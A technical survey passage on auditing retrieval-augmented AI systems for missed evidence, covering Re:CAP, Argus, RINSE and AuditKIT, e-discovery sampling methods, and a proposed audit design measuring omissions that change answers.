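An elusion test on a large corpus can take half a million labels for a single question. In 2026, researchers published four kinds of check that take less work. Re:CAP, developed by Joshi and colleagues at JPMorgan Chase, runs extra searches for topics that the first search may have missed. *With Argus Eyes* (Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) predicts, before a retriever is used, which people, places and organisations it will tend to miss. *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence* (Chen, Hua and Xiao, 2026) scores whether the retrieved passages are enough to answer the question. *A Unified Evaluation Spine for LLMs and Agentic Systems* (Arora, Avaiya and colleagues, 2026) presents AuditKIT, a software library that can compare saved search records with a list of known evidence.

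None of the four papers estimates how much relevant material a live system missed. Re:CAP only finds examples of missed material. AuditKIT can calculate recall, but only for evidence that somebody has already listed.

| Design | What it needs | What it produces | Estimates the amount missed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re:CAP | The live retriever and several hundred model calls per question | Examples of missed topics, with documents | No |
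| Argus | The embedding model and a large set of linked encyclopedia entries | Names that the retriever will probably miss | No |
| RINSE (Chen and colleagues) | The question and the retrieved passages | A score for whether the passages are enough | No |
| AuditKIT | Search records, and a list of the evidence each question requires | The share of the listed evidence retrieved | Only for the listed evidence |

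### How Re:CAP looks for gaps

Re:CAP runs alongside an existing system without changing it. An audit of one question has six steps.

1. The system answers the question as usual, and the audit software saves the answer and the retrieved documents.
2. A language model lists the topics in the answer. It then adds any topics that appear in the retrieved documents but not in the answer, so that the audit doesn't blame the retriever for something the answering model ignored. It also copies out names, dates and figures.
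3. The model writes five new questions about relevant topics that are not on the list. Some of them use one of the copied names, while others drop a condition from the original question or look for opposing evidence.
4. The same retriever searches for each new question and returns up to 50 documents. The software discards any it has already processed.
5. A model judges whether each remaining document adds a new topic, adds a new side of a known topic, repeats a known topic or is irrelevant. Only new topics and new sides count as gaps, and the software merges duplicates.
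6. The software goes back to step 3 and repeats the process until a round finds nothing new, or until it reaches a limit of three rounds or 50 topics.

For the central-bank question, the first list might contain the interest-rate decision and the market reaction. Given a new question about which committee members disagreed, the retriever might then rank the dissents first, even though they fell below the cutoff for the analyst's original question.

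One test question was about the nationality of the director of a 2008 film based on a novel by Jeanne DuPrau. The first search found neither the film nor the director. The model then wrote one query about the director of *City of Ember* and another about the citizenship of Gil Kenan, and the retriever returned Kenan's biography. The model had apparently learned both names in training. It could not have supplied a name that appears only in a company's private files.

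### What the extra searches recovered

Joshi and colleagues first tested Re:CAP on public collections with known relevant documents. MuSiQue and HotpotQA contain questions that need facts from two to four documents. TREC-COVID has 50 questions about the pandemic, with an average of about 493 relevant documents each.

The researchers measured what share of the relevant documents that Re:CAP recovered were outside the top 500 results for the original question. The table shows this share for keyword search, embedding search, a merged ranking of the two, and all three lists together.

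| Outside the top 500 of | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | TREC-COVID |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Keyword search | 29.4% | 9.2% | 48.0% |
| Embedding search | 14.8% | 13.7% | 48.0% |
| Merged search | 22.6% | 3.7% | 30.0% |
| All three lists | 10.0% | 2.5% | 21.2% |

The paper's main claim is that ordinary search could not reach 9% to 29% of the recovered documents, or 48% on TREC-COVID. Those figures come from the keyword row. But Re:CAP used the merged search in these tests, so the merged row is a fairer comparison because it separates what the new questions added from the benefit of a better retriever. On HotpotQA, only four of the 174 recovered documents were missing from all three lists.

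On MuSiQue, Re:CAP retrieved an average of 238 documents per question and reached 90.1% recall, compared with 77.2% for the top 500 results of the merged search. On HotpotQA, the difference could be due to chance. On TREC-COVID, Re:CAP found 22.1% of the relevant documents, slightly less than the 24.1% in the top 500 keyword results and well below the 32.6% in the top 1,000. When a question has hundreds of relevant documents, reading further down the ranking can recover more of them, although it may miss a different part of the evidence.

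Three JPMorgan Chase employees who were not authors of the paper then read 123 of the relevant documents that all three lists had missed. They compared each document with the system's original answer, without knowing how Re:CAP's judge had classified it. By majority vote, they found that 78.9% of the documents contained relevant information that the answer lacked, with a margin of error of about seven points.

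That figure is a better measure of the reach of the extra searches than of the quality of the gaps Re:CAP reports. The sample included at least one document that Re:CAP's judge had classed as repetition, about laboratory findings in COVID-19 patients of different ages. All three readers said this document added something new.

### Audits of two live systems

Joshi and colleagues also audited 200 questions on each of two live systems. AI Search, a research assistant, covers about 123 million passages and gives its model ten documents per question. NEWS QA covers about 70 million passages and gives its model an average of 47 documents.

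The median audit cost per question was $1.68 for AI Search and $1.79 for NEWS QA, but one long briefing request cost $24.86. Judging the documents one by one accounted for about 98% of the model calls. On HotpotQA, replacing GPT-4.1 with a smaller version throughout the audit cut the cost by 78% and lowered recall by only half a percentage point. At these prices, a developer could afford to audit a sample of questions before changing the index or the retriever, though probably not every question that users ask.

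The three readers checked 180 documents the judge had counted as gaps, each from a different live question. They found new information in 73.9% of them, so roughly a quarter added nothing to the answer. The readers did not check the documents the judge had rejected, so the result doesn't show how many real gaps the judge missed.

Re:CAP found at least one gap for nearly every live question, including 197 of the 200 on NEWS QA. Its gap rate, the number of gap topics divided by the total number of topics, averaged 0.991 for AI Search and 0.955 for NEWS QA. The rate is a poor way to compare systems because it is at or near its maximum for almost every question, which leaves it little room to rise if retrieval gets worse.

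The reported gap rates also don't fit the definition. For AI Search, the rate was exactly 1.0 on 189 of the 200 questions, which would mean that the original answers to those questions contributed no topics. But 1,101 topics came from the original answers, and the other 11 questions could account for at most 550 of those, given the limit of 50 topics per question. The topic counts imply an overall rate of about 77%. Until the researchers explain the difference, the topic counts are safer to use.

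Fewer than a third of the live audits ended because a round found nothing new. Most of the others stopped at the limit on rounds or topics, and on NEWS QA the 50-topic limit applied to 40.5% of questions. The number of gaps found therefore depends partly on these limits.

### Whether the gap count follows retrieval quality

A useful monitoring score should get worse when the retriever does. On MuSiQue, Joshi and colleagues found an average of 4.12 gaps per question with keyword search and 3.84 with merged search, the better retriever. The difference of 0.28 is in the expected direction but only about 1.5 times the standard deviation between repeated audits of the same system (0.19).

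When the researchers increased the merged search from 10 documents to 50, the average number of gaps rose from 3.61 to 3.93, even though giving the model more documents should leave fewer gaps. A developer who relied on the gap count could have concluded that retrieving more documents had made coverage worse.

Re:CAP's recall was much steadier, with a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points over three runs. The researchers advise developers to treat a drop of five points or more as a real deterioration. But developers would have to build a labelled test set before they could calculate recall for a live system.

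The researchers also removed known relevant documents from the first search's results for 91 questions and checked whether Re:CAP would find them again. It recovered between 98% and 100% of them, and the number of gaps rose from 3.6 to about 5. This is a good test of whether the software works, but it is an easy test of detection because the retriever had ranked all the removed documents in its top ten for the original question. In a real miss, the retriever ranks a relevant document too low.

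In the same test, overall recall fell by 11 to 13 points, even though Re:CAP recovered nearly all the removed documents. With less evidence in the first results, the original answer was poorer, and the model had less information to use when it wrote the new questions. The audit can therefore work worst on questions where the first search misses the most evidence.

### Blind spots that the audit can share

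Re:CAP takes its starting names from the system's answer, so an error in the answer can misdirect the whole audit. One HotpotQA question asked for the nationality of an actor in *The Monster*. The answering model wrongly named Toma Caragiu, a Romanian actor. The audit model then wrote questions about Caragiu's citizenship and birthplace, and the retriever never returned the page on the right actor, Zoe Kazan.

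Failures of this kind were more common than mistakes by the judge. Joshi and colleagues examined 43 cases on MuSiQue, HotpotQA and a third collection in which Re:CAP found less than an ordinary search returning the same number of documents. Of the 64 relevant documents it missed, 61 appeared in none of the extra searches, and the judge rejected the other three.

The judge, GPT-4.1, may still share blind spots with the model that wrote the answer, since both came from OpenAI. The researchers gave 1,000 of the judge's decisions to two newer OpenAI models. The stronger one, GPT-5.5, agreed with GPT-4.1 roughly 81% to 89% of the time about whether a document was new, while GPT-4.1 agreed with itself 94% of the time. A judge from another company would have been a better test, because the newer OpenAI models may share the same blind spots.

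The judge's instructions could also cause it to overlook important evidence. A topic is defined as a kind of information that would deserve its own paragraph, and the judge is instructed to mark a document as repetition when in doubt. If the shop's refund conditions are already on the topic list, the judge could treat "Custom orders are final" as one more detail about refunds, even though that sentence reverses the answer about the engraved ring.

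Documents that contradict known information don't count as gaps either. The judge can label a document "contradictory," but the software treats documents with that label as not new. The judge used the label only once in 149,063 live decisions, so it probably put most conflicting documents under other labels.

A reported gap may also make no difference to the conclusion. In one live example, a user asked why Tyler Technologies' share price had been falling. The answer cited government budget cuts, disappointing earnings, customers' slow move to the cloud and analysts' downgrades. Re:CAP added a share buyback plan, an acquisition and a list of business risks. The buyback was new information, but the paper describes it as the company's response to a low share price, so it would hardly change the explanation for the fall.

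The human readers checked for new information, not for a changed conclusion, so their results don't show how many of the gaps were material omissions.

### Predicting misses before anyone searches

Argus does not need user questions. Taghavi and colleagues tested whether a document's embedding already shows that a retriever will have trouble finding it. They took a large random sample of entities, such as people, places and buildings, from Wikidata, a public database of entities and the links between them. They used the first paragraph of each entity's Wikipedia page as its document.

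The researchers used linked entities as queries. For example, Romanesque architecture is linked to a church called St. Martin's, so a search based on the paragraph about the architecture should find the church. They mixed the church's paragraph with 799 unrelated ones and checked whether the retriever ranked it in the top 50. An entity's score is the share of its linked queries for which this happened:

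score = queries that return the entity in the top 50 / all linked queries tested

Random ranking would give an average score of about 6%. Contriever, an older embedding retriever, averaged only about 11%, and newer retrievers did better. A low score does not always mean the retriever made a mistake, because two linked entities can have opening paragraphs with little in common.

For each retriever, the researchers then trained a small model to predict this score from the entity's embedding alone. Across eight retrievers, the correlation between predicted and actual scores ranged from 0.64 to 0.78. The predictions put 66% to 80% of entities in the correct band (low, middle or high). The 80% was for Contriever, whose entities mostly belong in the low band. With the three bands weighted equally, the model's accuracy for Contriever was only about half, compared with a third for always guessing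 the same band.

As a warning system, Argus flags too many names to give a developer much idea where to look first. At the standard threshold, it marked 49% to 96% of the names in three document collections as likely to be missed, depending on the collection and the retriever.

The predictions may be more useful for repairing an index. Taghavi and colleagues added short Wikipedia descriptions to documents containing flagged names. Ranking quality in the top ten results rose by an average of 4.5 points on a 100-point scale that gives more credit to relevant documents near the top.

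It is less clear that choosing the right names caused the gain. With the retriever BGE-M3, the average score on three parts of the BRIGHT benchmark was 10.4 originally, 11.5 after adding descriptions for randomly chosen names, and 13.9 after adding them for the names Argus flagged. The large difference between the last two scores is hard to explain, because Argus had flagged 95% of the names in the full benchmark, so a random selection of the same size should have contained mostly the same names.

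Argus also can't show whether a retriever missed anything for a particular question. It might warn that searches will tend to miss a committee member's name, but not that the central-bank answer left out that member's dissent. Names of internal projects or products, which don't appear in Wikidata, could behave differently from the entities in its training data.

### Judging whether the passages are enough

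Chen and colleagues tried to detect missing evidence before the model answers. They cite Joren and colleagues (2025), who called passages "sufficient context" if a careful reader could answer the question from them alone. Joren and colleagues found that insufficient passages could be worse than none, with wrong answers rising from 10.2% with no passages to 66.1% with insufficient ones.

Telling a model to decline does not reliably stop it from answering when the documents lack the answer. Chen and colleagues instructed 12 open models to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. Depending on the model, they still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of 300 such questions. They also refused up to 29.7% of another 300 questions that the documents did answer. All 12 models were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters.

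Commercial products vary just as widely. In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) asked three products 18 questions, three times each, after checking that the answers were not in the corpus. Google's product answered 98.1% of the time, OpenAI's 22.2%, and that of their own company, CustomGPT.ai, 16.7%. With so few questions, the difference between the two lower figures may be due to chance. Of the 53 answers from Google's product, 33 were correct, presumably from the model's training, but a user could not have assumed that the documents supported them.

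Chen and colleagues built a small scoring program, RINSE, that runs before the answering model. It combines three measurements:

- whether some passage covers each part of the question
- whether any passage contains text that looks like an answer
- whether a small language model's internal signals resemble those it produces when the passages are sufficient

The researchers tested RINSE on pairs of cases, one with enough evidence and one without. For some pairs they replaced a necessary passage with an irrelevant one, and for others they kept the passage and changed the question. RINSE gave the higher score to the case with enough evidence in 83.7% of pairs, averaged over six datasets, where chance would be 50%. GPT-6 Luna, a much larger model, scored 78.4%. But GPT-6 Luna gave only yes-or-no verdicts, and it gave both cases the same verdict in 26% to 57% of pairs, depending on the dataset.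 Each of these ties counted as half. On results from real search engines, the two models scored about the same, with 81.3% for RINSE and 80.0% for GPT-6 Luna.

Some of the tests were easier than they look. In one dataset, choosing the case with more passages was right 89.1% of the time. RINSE scored 92.6% there, but only 77.3% on pairs with equal numbers of passages.

Using RINSE to decide whether the 12 models should answer a question had a modest benefit. The models answered 51.1% of the questions with insufficient evidence, down from 63.6%, but they also answered fewer of the questions with sufficient evidence, 78.3% instead of 86.1%.

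RINSE can detect a gap only if the question and the retrieved passages reveal it. If the passages identify a film's director but not the director's birthplace, a question about the birthplace exposes the gap. But the shop's refund rule appears to answer the customer's question completely and doesn't hint at an exception, so RINSE would probably give it a high score. As Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari proved, ruling out misses requires checking documents outside the retrieved set. A low score doesn't prove that retrieval missed something either, because the missing evidence may not be in the corpus.

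### Checks on saved records

AuditKIT can detect the missing exception if someone has recorded in advance that the question requires it. For each test question, a person lists a complete set of evidence, such as the refund rule and the exception for custom orders. The software then compares that list with a record of what the system retrieved, and would count the rule alone as incomplete.

Arora and colleagues include seven checks of this kind, none of which needs a language model:

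- whether the system retrieved a complete set of evidence
- whether that evidence was still there in the final prompt
- whether the documents were current on the date of the question
- whether the user had permission to read them
- whether the cited passages exist and support the answer
- whether the numbers in the answer are correct
- whether the system declined to answer exactly when it should have

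The first two checks can show where the system lost information. If the retriever returned the exception but a later step dropped it from the prompt, the system would pass the first check and fail the second. The software works from a saved, dated copy of the corpus, so an auditor can repeat a check after the live index has changed. It reports "unknown" instead of a pass or a fail when a record is incomplete, as happens with systems that save their citations but not their full search results.

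There is little evidence that these checks work in practice. The paper demonstrates three of the seven in a short code example about a bank's lending limit. Its only retrieval experiment used more ordinary scores on six HotpotQA questions, each with ten candidate paragraphs, two of them relevant. BM25 and another keyword method each found at least one relevant paragraph for five of the six questions. BM25 found nine of the 12 relevant paragraphs and the other method found seven, a difference that doesn't show up when only successful questions are counted. Six questions are too few to rank the two methods.

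AuditKIT's recall has the same weakness as the *Context Recall* score in Ragas, because it leaves out any evidence that the person who wrote the list didn't know about.

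## Which review methods transfer to retrieval-augmented models

Lawyers developed their checks for a search that runs once, over a fixed collection, and is meant to find nearly every relevant document. Usually none of these conditions hold when someone asks a retrieval-augmented model a question.

### How answering a question differs from a legal review

In Broiler Chicken, one sample of 3,000 documents tested a whole review. A research assistant may receive thousands of questions a day, each with its own excluded pool. Labels from one question are of little use for the next, because a passage that is irrelevant to a question about inflation may answer one about the committee's votes. Labeling that many documents for every question would be far too expensive.

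Litigants also search a collection that stays largely fixed once gathered. The index behind a retrieval-augmented model may change daily, so an audit can soon be out of date.

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari treat relevance as a fixed property of a question and a passage. This suits a lawsuit, where a party has to hand over relevant documents even if they add little to what the other side has. Someone asking a question only needs enough evidence for the right answer, so whether a missed passage matters depends on what else the retriever returned. If two documents record the central bank's dissents, the model needs only one of them.

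Lawyers label the samples in a legal review, but when an audit of a retrieval-augmented model covers hundreds of questions, a language model has to do most of the labelling. If the labelling model shares the retriever's weaknesses, it will overlook the same passages.

These differences mostly disappear when a company asks a model to find every contract with a particular clause. That task is essentially a legal review, because there is one request, the developer can freeze the collection for a week, and the model must find every match. The review methods therefore transfer much better to this task than to the other one.

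| Method | "Find every contract with this clause" | "Answer this question" |
|---|---|---|
| Recall sampling | Transfers, unless the clause is very rare | Works only in a small corpus or on evidence people already know about |
| Plain elusion test | Can reveal faults, but makes a poor pass mark | Does not transfer |
| Stratified blind sample | Transfers best | Blind judging transfers, random sampling does not |
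| Stopping rule | Transfers if the collection is frozen | Can set a search budget, without a guarantee |
| Negotiated protocol | Transfers almost unchanged | Transfers with new terms, if somebody has a reason to object |

### Finding every contract with a given clause

Suppose a company has 40,000 contracts and wants to find every one that lets the other side cancel if the company's ownership changes. About 1,750 contain such a clause. No audit is needed to show that an ordinary retrieval-augmented model would fail at this. With k at 50, it can list at most 50 contracts, so its recall can't exceed 3%. A system for this job has to read far down the ranking, or skip retrieval and have the language model read every contract.

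Suppose the developer sends the 5,000 highest-ranked contracts to the language model, which reads each one and lists 1,800. The contracts it lists, those it reads but doesn't list, and those it never receives correspond closely to the three groups from Broiler Chicken. A lawyer labels a random sample from each group without knowing which group a contract came from.

| Group | Contracts | Sample | Clause present in sample | Estimated total |
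|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Listed by the model | 1,800 | 500 | 450 | 1,620 |
| Read by the model but not listed | 3,200 | 500 | 10 | 64 |
| Never retrieved | 35,000 | 2,000 | 4 | 70 |

recall ≈ 1,620 / (1,620 + 64 + 70) = 92%

Recall is at least about 83% when the 5% risk of error is split equally among the three samples. A company can afford three thousand labels for a search it runs once before a merger. The developer can also use the groups to see what to repair, since the model missed about 64 contracts when reading and the retriever missed about 70.

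The result depends on the lawyer labeling whole contracts rather than chunks, because the clause may be in a chunk that the index dropped. It also depends on someone sampling the files that the software never indexed, such as scans without readable text. The Future Society's template tests keyword filters separately for the same reason.

A plain elusion test would use only the last row of the table. It is a quick way to find missed contracts, from which a developer can learn what the retriever handles badly. But it is nearly useless for deciding whether a system passes, because a system that found only a third of the 1,750 contracts would have an elusion of about 3%, the limit in the Cerebras agreement.

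None of these samples works well for rare clauses. If only 20 of the 40,000 contracts contain the clause and the system finds 16, a sample of 2,000 excluded contracts has about a 19% chance of including any of the four it missed. A sample with none of them would guarantee only that recall is at least about 22%. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of the four, lawyers would have to label about 21,000 contracts. It would make more sense to have the model read all 40,000 and then test how well it reads them.

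The stopping rule from Lewis, Yang and Frieder also works here. About 4% of the contracts contain the clause, so lawyers would label roughly 680 random contracts to find 30 that have it. They would then go down the system's ranking until they had reached 28 of those 30, which gives 95% confidence that recall is at least 80%. The company has to keep the collection fixed until then, and the ranking has to include every contract.

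### Answering a single question

Random sampling is impractical for finding passages that the retriever missed. If it missed four passages in a million for a single question, an auditor would have to label about half the corpus for a 95% chance of finding even one. Pooling many questions does not reduce the work. With 300 questions and four missed passages for each, 1,200 of the 300 million question-passage pairs are misses, and the auditor would need about 750,000 labels for the same chance.

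Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari recognise that relevant pairs may be rare in a large corpus. They suggest that it may be more useful to measure recall, start from items already known to be relevant, or set limits for each question. A developer could start from passages that people found without the retriever, such as those in analysts' notes. If the analysts supply 300 such passages and the retriever returns 240, recall on them is 80%, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. This figure covers only evidence the analysts found, and they may have missed the same oddly worded exceptions as the retriever. Without such a starting set, sampling to estimate recall is realistic only for something like a staff handbook, where people can label every chunk.

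The elusion test is not useful here because relevant passages are so rare that elusion is close to zero whether the retriever finds most of them or none.

Blinding is the part of the stratified blind sample worth keeping. The Irish barristers' labels varied widely when they tested documents their own side had discarded, and a developer who judges whether a missed passage mattered has a similar interest in the result. Someone who doesn't know which prompt produced which answer has less opportunity to favour one.

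Stopping rules are weaker for questions than for contracts. An agent that stops when its answer seems complete relies on the kind of impression that misled the lawyers in Blair and Maron's experiment. A developer could instead require the agent to continue until, say, three further searches leave its conclusion unchanged. That is a sensible way to use a limited number of searches, and it would often find the dissents. But all three searches could miss "Custom orders are final" for the same reason the first one did, so the rule can't guarantee that the answer is complete. The patent-search rule from Fletcher and Stevenson has a similar limit, since it relies on where decisive documents ranked in earlier searches.

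### Measuring omissions that change the answer

For most questions, the quantity to measure is the rate of material omission, which is the share of answers whose conclusion would have changed if the model had received a passage that the retriever missed. Missing a fifth copy of the same wire story does not raise this rate, but missing a dissent can.

Rerunning the model also reduces the dependence on relevance labels. Two reviewers may disagree about whether a passage on gift wrapping is relevant to a refund, but the auditor can add the passage to the prompt and see whether the answer changes. If a labelling model wrongly marks a passage as relevant, the auditor will usually find that adding it doesn't change the answer. The auditor will still miss passages that the labelling model wrongly rejects.

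The rate depends on the answering model as well as the retriever. A model that ignores exceptions would approve the refund with or without the missing sentence, so the omission would appear immaterial. An auditor therefore has to check how often the model changes its answer when given decisive evidence. A changed answer can also be worse, for example when the missed passage is last year's returns policy and the retriever was right to leave it out.

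### An audit of 300 questions

The audit proposed below estimates a live system's rate of material omission. Its design combines methods described earlier and does not come from a published study.

1. **Freeze the system.** The developer saves a copy of the index and fixes the chunking, filters, retriever, k, reranker, prompt and model version. The auditor writes down the rules for the remaining steps before seeing any questions.
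2. **Sample the questions.** The auditor draws 300 questions at random from the system's logs for a recent period, along with any earlier messages that the model received. The system answers each question from the frozen index, and the auditor saves the retrieved passages in order.
3. **Search for missed passages.** For each question, the auditor collects the results ranked below the cutoff, down to position 200. The auditor adds the top 50 results from BM25 and from a second embedding model, then uses a language model to write gap questions, as Re:CAP does. The chunks immediately before and after each retrieved chunk are worth including too, because they are a cheap way to recover an exception that chunking cut off from its rule.
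4. **Select what to add.** A language model from a different company than the answering model picks up to ten passages that could alter the answer, keeping any it is unsure about. If it finds none, the question counts as unchanged.
5. **Rerun the answers.** The answering model gets four versions of the prompt, five times each. One is the original prompt, which sets the baseline. One is the same prompt again. One has the missed passages added. One has irrelevant passages of the same total length, in the same positions.
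6. **Compare the conclusions.** A judge who doesn't know which prompt produced each answer writes down its conclusion in a line, such as "refund allowed". The auditor takes the conclusion that at least three of the five runs share and records "no settled conclusion" if there is none.

The auditor counts a change if it would lead a reader to act differently or to believe something that contradicts the first answer. For example, a change from "the committee agreed" to "two members voted against" counts, but adding the name of the committee's chair doesn't.

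The repeated prompt shows how often conclusions change by chance. The irrelevant passages show how often conclusions change because the prompt is longer or the order is different. Length matters because longer prompts lower the accuracy of many models. The irrelevant passages should come from the same searches as the missed ones, and someone should confirm that they are irrelevant before they are used. Random text would be easier for the model to ignore, which would make the control too weak.

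Zhou and Qian (2026), in *Query-Aware Source-Risk Triage for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, set out similar rules for a different experiment, which they have not yet run. It would test whether flagging sources with a commercial or political interest improves answers. They would give every version of the system the same saved search results, because running the search again could change the ranks or the available pages. They would also fix the model version, the prompt and the order of sources, and keep the evaluators blind.

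When auditing an agent, the auditor must also decide when to add the missed passages. Adding them just before the agent writes its answer measures their effect on the answer but not on the searches the agent would have run next. Returning them in the results of an earlier search would test both, but the agent may then take different steps on every run, which makes the comparison much noisier. Adding them just before the answer is simpler and is the better starting point.

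The audit would need 6,000 answers, 20 per question. At Re:CAP's median price of about $1.70 per question, the gap questions and the model's judgements would cost roughly $500, or more if the sample included several long briefing requests. People would still have to check the irrelevant passages and read the answers that changed.

### Reading the results

Suppose no conclusion changes when the auditor adds the missed passages. Let q be the share of all questions on which this search would reveal a changed conclusion. The formula for a clean elusion test gives its upper limit:

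q = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.99%

The rate of material omissions the search can detect is therefore below about 1%, at 95% confidence. One changed conclusion would raise this limit to about 1.6%, and three would raise it to 2.6%.

Each prompt is run five times because a single run would rarely produce a clean result, even if the retriever had missed nothing. If a model's conclusions changed by chance on 2% of questions, the probability of seeing no changes across 300 questions would be about 0.2%.

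Some noise will remain, so the auditor has to compare how often conclusions change under each prompt. Suppose that 6 of 300 conclusions change when the original prompt runs again, 9 change with irrelevant passages added, and 21 change with the missed passages added. Most of the 9 changes are probably ordinary randomness, since 6 occurred with no added text. Subtracting 9 from 21 leaves 12 questions, so the estimated rate of material omission is 4%. If 4 questions changed with both kinds of passage, 17 only with the missed ones, and 5 only with the irrelevant ones, the margin of error is about three points, which puts the rate between 1% and 7%.

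People should read all 21 changed answers and separate the changes that the added evidence justifies from those caused by an outdated or wrong passage. The developer needs to know about both, but only the justified changes are a reason to retrieve more.

The limit applies to the mix of questions in the logs. If a tenth of them concern drug doses, the sample includes about 30 dosing questions, and even with a clean result, the upper limit on the detectable rate for that group is 9.5%. A hospital would do better to draw 300 dosing questions and audit them separately. As with an elusion test, any change to the system calls for a new audit with new questions.

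### Passages that no search finds

The 1% limit covers only what the auditor's searches can find. The full rate has two parts:

all material omissions = omissions the searches can reveal + omissions they cannot reveal

The audit puts no limit on the second part. If each of the 300 questions had one decisive passage, worded so indirectly that no search in the audit returned it, every answer could be wrong and the auditor would still find no problems. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari's argument about labels on retrieved documents also applies to this wider search.

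If the auditor knew what share of material omissions the searches reveal, they could calculate an upper limit on the full rate by dividing the limit for revealed omissions by that share. A clean audit would put the full rate below about 2% if the searches revealed half of material omissions, and below about 10% if they revealed a tenth. Without a reliable figure for the share, the audit can't set a limit on the full rate.

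An auditor can roughly estimate the share of exceptions that the searches find by planting some. People write 50 exceptions in the style of the company's real documents and add them to a copy of the index, and the auditor counts how many the searches find. If they find 40, the share for planted exceptions is 80%, with a plausible range of 66% to 90%. The same test shows how often the answering model changes its conclusion when it receives a decisive passage. But the people who write the exceptions may not think of the wordings that a search would miss, such as the many names for one device that Blair and Maron kept finding.

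Using very different kinds of search helps more than looking further down the results of one. The lower results are ranked by the same scores that caused the miss, so a passage ranked 50,000th won't appear in the top 200. Keyword and embedding searches tend to miss different passages, but both would miss an exception that a language model recognises only by reading the whole document. If the corpus is small, the auditor can have a model read all of it for a few of the questions.

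### Who would negotiate the terms

The auditor in this design makes many choices that can make the system look better than it is, such as searching weakly for missed passages or defining a changed conclusion narrowly. Lawyers handle such choices by negotiating a protocol with the party that a bad search would hurt. Three kinds of opponent could fill that role in an audit of a retrieval-augmented model.

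When a bank buys an AI research assistant, the bank has the documents and the questions, but the vendor controls the chunking and the retriever. They could write the audit into the contract. The bank has the most leverage before it signs, much as litigants do before a judge approves their protocol. The plaintiffs in *Schulte* asked for elusion figures that their earlier agreement didn't require, and they didn't get them.

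**A regulator and a provider.** The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, provides a possible legal form for a coverage audit agreed between a regulator and a provider. A company under investigation can offer commitments to the AI Office, the European Commission's enforcement body. The AI Office can make them binding, and it can reopen the case and impose fines if the company breaks them. It must also publish the main content of the decision. But the commitments must serve compliance with the AI Act, so the AI Office would have to tie a coverage audit to a duty already in the Act.

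**Opposing litigants.** If one side uses a retrieval-augmented model to find documents for the other, the parties can use the Broiler Chicken samples with few changes. If an expert witness uses such a model to answer questions, the opponent has more reason to ask for the index and the retrieved passages, and could then run its own searches.

A protocol for any of these pairs should fix the following terms before the auditor draws the sample:

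- the questions the sample will represent, and any groups that need a sample of their own
- the documents in the corpus, including those the software could not read or filtered out
- the searches for missed passages, and how much each side may spend on them
- what counts as a changed conclusion, and who judges it
- the sample size and the number of repeat runs
- the records and examples each side will receive
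- the rate that requires a repair, and who pays for the new sample afterwards
- the changes that require a new audit, such as a different embedding model, chunk size or answering model

The term on searches matters most. The party that gains from finding omissions should be free to add searches, because extra searching can only raise the number of omissions found. A bank's analysts know that the institution publishes dissents separately and would look for them, while a vendor paid to pass the audit has no reason to. To keep the workings of its retriever secret, the vendor could run the analysts' queries itself and return the passages.

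A numerical pass mark is easier to defend here than in a lawsuit because the audit has already filtered out trivial omissions. Peck refused to set one in a lawsuit because a single important email could matter more than many trivial ones. The parties should still read the changed answers as well as count them, since telling a patient the wrong dose is worse than telling a customer the wrong returns policy.

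### When nobody is on the other side

Many systems have no such opponent. For example, when a company's own staff use an internal assistant, the team that built it reports on how well it works. Someone using a free answer engine can't negotiate and doesn't know what the answer left out.

A company can create some of the missing pressure to find omissions by assigning the search to a separate team and judging that team by how many it finds. It can file the audit plan with someone outside the project before sampling the questions, so that nobody can quietly drop a group of questions with embarrassing results. It could also pay users and experts for each missed passage that changes an answer. Payments work here because one example proves an omission, and the company can check it in a few reruns. The company can't use these reports to estimate how often omissions occur, because people will look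 where they expect to find them.

For public products, an outside auditor would need access that only the company or a regulator can grant. The European Union regulation lets the AI Office appoint independent experts and auditors and order companies to give access to their AI systems. According to *When the agent becomes a witness* (Robinson, 2026), the office is responsible for AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, and for those integrated into very large online platforms and search engines. ChatGPT and Google's AI Overviews appear to qualify. However, the office would be checking compliance with the Act and would not necessarily examine what an answer left out.

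### Records the audit needs

Nobody can run the 300-question audit, or investigate a single disputed answer, without records from the time of the answer. The developer needs to keep six things:

- **Index version:** which documents and chunks the retriever could have returned at that moment.
- **Chunking settings:** the chunk size, overlap and splitting method, any filter on short chunks, and a list of files the software failed to read.
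- **Queries:** the user's words, every rewritten query, the filters, and for an agent, each search in order.
- **Ranks:** the identifiers and scores of the results before and after reranking, continuing well past the cutoff.
- **Passages shown:** the exact text in the final prompt, in order, after any trimming.
- **Model and prompt:** the version of the answering model, its settings and the developer's instructions.

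The ranks past the cutoff are the easiest to neglect, but they show whether the retriever placed a missing document just below the cutoff or far below it, which is the most common question in a dispute. If k was 10 and the log shows the dissents at position 12, the developer knows what to change, but if they are not in the top 200, a larger k would not have helped.

Zhou and Qian had reviewers rate 200 web pages but kept no dated copies of the pages or digital fingerprints of their content, so nobody can repeat the retrieval exactly. When the reviewers tried to rate the pages, 14 were already unavailable, incomplete or the wrong page.

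Saving the index needn't take much storage. A chunk of 300 tokens takes up about 1,200 bytes of text, and an embedding of 1,024 numbers takes up about 4,100 bytes at ordinary precision. A million chunks therefore need about 5 gigabytes, and a corpus of 123 million chunks, the size of JPMorgan Chase's AI Search, needs about 650 gigabytes. The developer doesn't have to copy the whole index every day. If the software marks deleted chunks with a date instead of erasing them, anyone can later work out which chunks existed on a given day, and 5,000 new chunks a night add less than 30 megabytes. The log should also hold the original ranks, because large embedding indexes often use approximate search, and a rebuilt index may not return exactly the same results.

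Hosted services complicate record-keeping. OpenAI's file search returns its results only on request, so a developer who doesn't ask for them at the time may have no record of what the model received. Privacy is a harder problem. A person may have a legal right to have a document erased, and users' questions can be as sensitive as the documents. A protocol could let the developer delete a document's text but keep its identifier, its rank and the reason for deletion. An auditor could then tell that the text was missing, but not whether it had affected the model's answer.

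### What the law requires companies to keep

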